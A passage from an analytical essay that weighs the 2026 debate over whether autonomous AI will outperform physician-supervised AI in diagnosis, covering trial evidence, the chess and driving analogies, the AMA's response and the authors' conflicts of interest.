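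The JAMA essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet it cites GPT-4's 92 percent in Goh's trial, and GPT-4 is old too. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since an old model's success suggests that a new model can do at least as well, while its failure tells us little about a new model. But if studies of old models disagree this much, the results probably depend a great deal on the choice of cases and physicians, which better models won't change.

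### Better at five tasks, or better for each patient?

An average lead on each task doesn't guarantee better care as a whole, because a patient needs all the tasks done and some that aren't on the list. Suppose physicians do each of five steps correctly 80 percent of the time, while an AI does four of them correctly 90 percent of the time and the fifth only 50 percent. If mistakes at each step are independent, both will complete all five correctly in about 33 percent of cases, because the AI's one weak step cancels its lead on the other four. In an ordinary visit, the weak step could be the physical examination, which is not among the essay's five tasks.

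Doing better than physicians may also not be good enough. In their September reply to critics, Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite ratings of how well AMIE and physicians asked actors about their family history. The ratings were favourable 50 percent of the time for AMIE and 21 percent of the time for physicians. A hospital would still have reason to worry about a system that asks about family history well only half the time.

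The measure of good treatment also favours whoever follows guidelines most closely. In The Blaze's *AI doesn’t know you, but a good physician does* (2026), an internist objects that the evidence behind many guidelines is moderate or weak. He is right that following them isn't the same as helping the patient. A frail patient with five diseases may do better on fewer drugs than the guidelines for those diseases recommend in total, and a physician who leaves out a drug could lose points for a good decision.

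Averages can also hide patients for whom the AI does worse. The authors mention two exceptions, cases with atypical features and atrial fibrillation that comes and goes. A hospital can't simply send atypical cases to a physician, because often nobody knows a case is atypical until someone has diagnosed it. Small groups are also a problem, because a group that makes up 2 percent of patients would supply about two of the 98 patients in the Boston study, too few to assess AMIE's accuracy for that group.

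### From present studies to 2030

The forecast about "some, maybe many" workflows is vague. IDx-DR has been allowed to screen for diabetic eye disease without a clinician since 2018, so the forecast is already true of one narrow workflow. If it means most diagnosis in physicians' offices, it is a much bolder prediction and needs different evidence.

Emanuel answers the objection that AI falls short in practice by pointing out that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his forecast looks four years ahead. Models have improved very fast, and it would be unwise to assume they are about to stop. But the evidence for this trend comes mostly from written cases, and o1-preview already scored a median of 97 percent on Goh's vignettes. The forecast depends on how well AI does with real patients, who may forget things and change their story, and there is no comparable series of results with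 them that could show a trend.

Emanuel told Southwick that unsettled rules on regulation, liability and payment are holding back tests in real clinics. But regulators want evidence before they change the rules. Utah's pilots are one way to break this deadlock, because they let a system start under close supervision. Large trials are slower, and by the time one reported its results, the developer would probably have replaced the model it tested.

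Deskilling is a poor reason to expect better care from AI. If AI stays at 90 percent accuracy while physicians fall from 80 to 70 percent, the gap doubles, but the AI's diagnoses don't improve. Emanuel also expects hospitals to need skilled physicians when a power failure or cyberattack takes computers offline. If physicians stop diagnosing, hospitals will need another way to maintain their skills.

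### What happened to human-computer teams in chess

Chess offers a precedent for people improving a machine's performance at first and later making it worse. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. An unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers, according to Medical Economics.

The years in between are the most relevant to medicine. In 1998, Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, an online tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won it against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov thought their skill at directing the computers made up for their weaker chess.

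So the best teams seem to have kept an advantage for some years after computers could beat people, perhaps as many as twelve. This counts against the essay's third step as a general rule, although it supports the prediction that machines will eventually do better alone. It also suggests that a good method of working with the machine can matter more than expertise. Everett's trial gives some support to that idea in medicine, since physicians with a redesigned workflow scored higher than those in Goh's trial.

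Playing chess is more like diagnosing from a written vignette than diagnosing a patient in person. Both players see the whole board, so a person has no information that the computer lacks. A physician may see that a patient is struggling to breathe when nobody has typed it in. A chess program can also play millions of games and learn the result of each one, whereas many patients recover without anyone confirming what was wrong with them.

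### Whether the driving comparison measures the same thing

Wachter (2026) published Emanuel and Baker-Butler's September reply on his website, in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They compare keeping physicians in the loop to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, which they say kill 70 percent more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

In a car with automatic braking, a person drives and the machine corrects her mistakes, whereas the essay objects to having the machine diagnose and a person correct it. The closest medical match to automatic braking is AI Consult in Kenya, which warns a clinical officer about possible errors. A physician who reviews an AI is most like a safety driver who watches a self-driving car, and the 70 percent figure does not measure how often such drivers help or interfere.

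Deaths are also too rare for a precise comparison yet. The United States has a little more than one road death per 100 million miles driven. By the usual statistical standards, a driverless fleet would have to drive about three billion miles to establish a difference of this size in deaths, far more than Waymo has driven. The figure therefore probably relies on less serious crashes or on a projection. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate, and remote staff can guide them in unclear situations, so its record doesn't show how safely the cars would drive anywhere without human help.

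Waymo's evidence comes from real roads, where a crash counts regardless of what an expert thinks of the driving, whereas studies of autonomous diagnosis mostly compare scores that experts give. A record of real outcomes, like Waymo's crash data, is much closer to what a patient would want to know before relying on an AI, but medicine doesn't yet have one.

### The doorman

Wachter agrees with more of the essay than most of its critics do. He accepts that AI will often outperform physicians when someone gives it a curated set of facts, and that "we doctors may sometimes get in the way if we try to intervene". He also expects AI to learn to build an accurate picture of a case from messy facts, a skill that many physicians thought would remain human. He objects that physicians do much more than diagnose and choose treatments, and that patients will continue to value this other work.

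He explains the point with the example of doormen, who open the door but also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints. Expensive buildings still employ them. An owner who thinks the job is only to open the door may replace the doorman with an automatic door, and discover the other work only after the doorman has gone.

Chida (2026), in *The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine*, describes a visit that fits this argument. As a medical student, Chida concluded that a woman with abdominal pain and constipation had irritable bowel syndrome. Her supervisor asked the patient the same questions, then noticed she was looking at the ground and asked what was worrying her. The patient's sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer. The supervisor and the patient spent 15 minutes discussing the patient's fears and future screening.

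The supervisor still thought irritable bowel syndrome was the most likely cause, so noticing the patient's fear would not have raised his score on a test of diagnostic accuracy. But her sister's cancer was also a medical fact that affected her screening, and a program that asks every patient about family history might have found it. The story shows that the unnoticed work is real, but not that only a physician can do it or that the same physician has to make the diagnosis.

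Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping doormen doesn't cause deaths, whereas physicians make deadly mistakes. They cite an estimate of 12 million wrong diagnoses a year in the United States, and studies in which 15 to 35 percent of older people living outside institutions had prescriptions for drugs listed in guidelines as inappropriate for them. This is a fair answer to anyone who would keep physicians in diagnosis regardless of the harm to patients. But the 12 million is an estimate of physicians' errors, and AI could prevent far fewer. Emanuel told Southwick that nobody has a good idea of how often physicians misdiagnose patients.

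The reply also doesn't show that the unnoticed work is worthless, or that patients must give it up to get a better diagnosis. A hospital could let an AI make the diagnosis while a physician or nurse talks to the patient, just as a building can install an automatic door and keep its doorman. Wachter's argument is a reason to keep physicians in diagnosis only where their other work improves the diagnosis, as when a patient mentions a symptom only because she trusts the person asking.

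The September reply also rejects the Oxford study for using scripted illnesses. The reply cites the Cedars-Sinai visits as proof that AI outperforms physicians who have its advice, but nobody knows how many of those physicians saw the advice.

### The AMA's answer and what surveys measure

In the same week as the essay, the AMA published its own framework on physicians' role, written with the Digital Medicine Society. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) describes the framework, which holds that individual tasks will change as technology advances but that physicians have lasting responsibilities, including human connection, clinical judgement and stewardship of the technology.

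John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, raises several objections to the essay. The most specific are that many of the studies it cites were simulations or were not blinded, and that not all of them support its conclusion. He also cites the finding that people often communicate poorly with chatbots. These objections are sound and leave the case for removing physicians incomplete, but they don't show that physicians improve an AI's diagnoses.

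Whyte's other objections are about what medicine is. He asked Owens whether anyone would want a language model to treat them for chest pain in an emergency department. He also wrote on LinkedIn that Emanuel may be right about the tasks but "medicine is not a collection of tasks". Someone could agree with that and still want the more accurate diagnostician to make the diagnosis. The August framework lists clinical judgement among the responsibilities that will last, but doesn't show that physicians exercise it better than AI. The AMA's October framework on governance leaves this question more open, because it makes clinical authority depend on evidence and performance.

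Most physicians share Whyte's view. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey by Sermo, a social network for physicians, in which 99 percent of respondents wanted physicians to keep final authority over AI's recommendations. None thought AI should manage routine clinical decisions without oversight, and 92 percent thought AI was most valuable for reducing administrative work.

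These answers show how much resistance a hospital would meet if it removed physicians, but they aren't evidence that patients are safer with physicians involved. Physicians have an interest in keeping their work, and many who want the final say may have had little chance to see its results, since only 17 percent of those in the AMA's March survey used AI to help with diagnosis. In the dermatology study, physicians often kept a wrong answer after seeing the right one, so physicians' belief that they should have the final say is a poor guide to whether it helps.

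The polling described by KFF suggests that patients prefer a final human review, but this preference has the same limitation. Emanuel expects the public to be less forgiving of deaths caused by machines than of deaths caused by people. That attitude could delay a safer system, but a hospital can't ignore it, because patients who don't trust an AI may withhold facts or not come at all.

### Prasad's partial defence, and the authors' interests

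Prasad is surprised that anyone denies the essay's central claim could be true. AI has already solved mathematical problems that no person had, and he thinks physicians could well make its decisions worse. He is right that the possibility should be taken seriously, but the essay makes the much stronger claim that superior autonomous AI will likely be ready by 2030.

His best point is about the human touch. He guesses that an oncologist spends about 5 percent of the week discussing end-of-life care, and asks how much of that requires an oncologist. A palliative care doctor or a nurse with a good bedside manner might do it as well or better, perhaps at the patient's home. Comforting the dying isn't the only part of care that needs a person. But anyone who argues that physicians should keep a role in diagnosis because patients need company has to explain why the diagnostician must provide it.

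Prasad would rather doctors argued about decisions they can make in clinic tomorrow than about what AI may do in future. He dismisses this dispute too readily, because medical schools have to decide now what to teach students who will start practising after 2030.

Much of the anger at the essay has been about who wrote it. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* notes that Neal Khosla's company would benefit if regulators stopped requiring physicians to oversee AI, that Vinod Khosla has invested in both that company and OpenAI, and that Emanuel is a partner at a venture firm with healthcare investments. *JAMA* published the authors' biographies. Its press release called the opinion piece a "peer-reviewed study," and some news coverage then presented it as new research.

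Prasad answers that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend, which criticises the journal more than it defends the essay. The authors' interests are a good reason to check which studies they chose and how they described them, and some of their claims go further than the studies allow. But those interests don't make the argument wrong, and people without them have asked the same question. Months before the essay, Kolata's *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* quoted a Dr. Chen, who has not worked with AI companies, as saying that he and many colleagues were having to ask when to "get out of the way and let a computer take over".

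### Leaving a task, leaving diagnosis or leaving care

Critics and supporters disagree partly because they are answering different claims. One claim is that physicians should stop doing a particular task, such as screening for diabetic eye disease. Another is that they should stop making diagnoses of any kind but still examine patients, discuss treatment and operate. A third is that they should leave medical care altogether. Evidence for the first claim is not enough to establish the second, and even complete success by AI at diagnosis would not establish the third.

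Emanuel and his co-authors clearly make the first claim, predicting that AI alone will be better in some workflows. *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (Emanuel and Baker-Butler, 2026) limits the claim to "some medical tasks" in its title. The JAMA essay also comes close to making the second claim. Its opening says that AI-alone care is likely to be better in cognitive medical functions, and its five tasks cover most of what a physician does to reach a diagnosis. But the essay exempts radiology, so it doesn't yet apply this to every diagnosis.

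They don't make the third claim. Vinod Khosla expects to need physicians in surgery and emergency care, and Emanuel wants medical schools to put more emphasis on empathy and connecting with patients. In a later essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Khosla asks for willingness to "experiment with models that put AI in control". That request is more modest than the *JAMA* essay's forecast might suggest, and easier to defend, since an experiment could show the forecast is wrong. Critics who describe the authors as wanting AI to replace people's primary physicians are attacking something close to the third claim.

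Public debate in the autumn blurred these differences further. *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Even if he were right, using AI for a second opinion would not remove the physician who gives the first. In the same week, the consulting firm McKinsey asserted that AI can already perform 16 to 22 percent of outpatient care in the United States. That work may be spread in small pieces across nearly every visit, so clinics could not necessarily do without a fifth of their physicians.

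In an October reply, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman, a senior author on the emergency department study, argue that physicians have a role that doesn't depend on diagnosing better than AI. They accept that AI can match or exceed physicians in diagnosing from written cases and records. But according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they say that choosing what to do next has no single correct answer, because it means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. They think the person who answers for that choice should be a clinician who has reasoned about it and has a stake in the result.

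Parsons and Rodman expect a clinician who is accountable for the outcome to weigh her options differently from an AI system that faces no consequences. The difference may not help the patient, as with Toro-Tobon's endocrinologist, who has a reason to order a needless biopsy. Their argument is more persuasive when it concerns patients' goals. One man with early prostate cancer may accept a risk of incontinence to have the tumour removed, while another may prefer to wait, and a diagnostic score can't determine which choice is right for each of them.

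Physicians could still leave diagnosis under this reply, but leaving it completely would be difficult. To help a patient choose between surgery and waiting, a physician has to know how certain the diagnosis is and what else the patient might have. If she can't judge this herself, she depends on the model's own confidence estimate, and in the Boston study AMIE's confidence was not associated with its accuracy.
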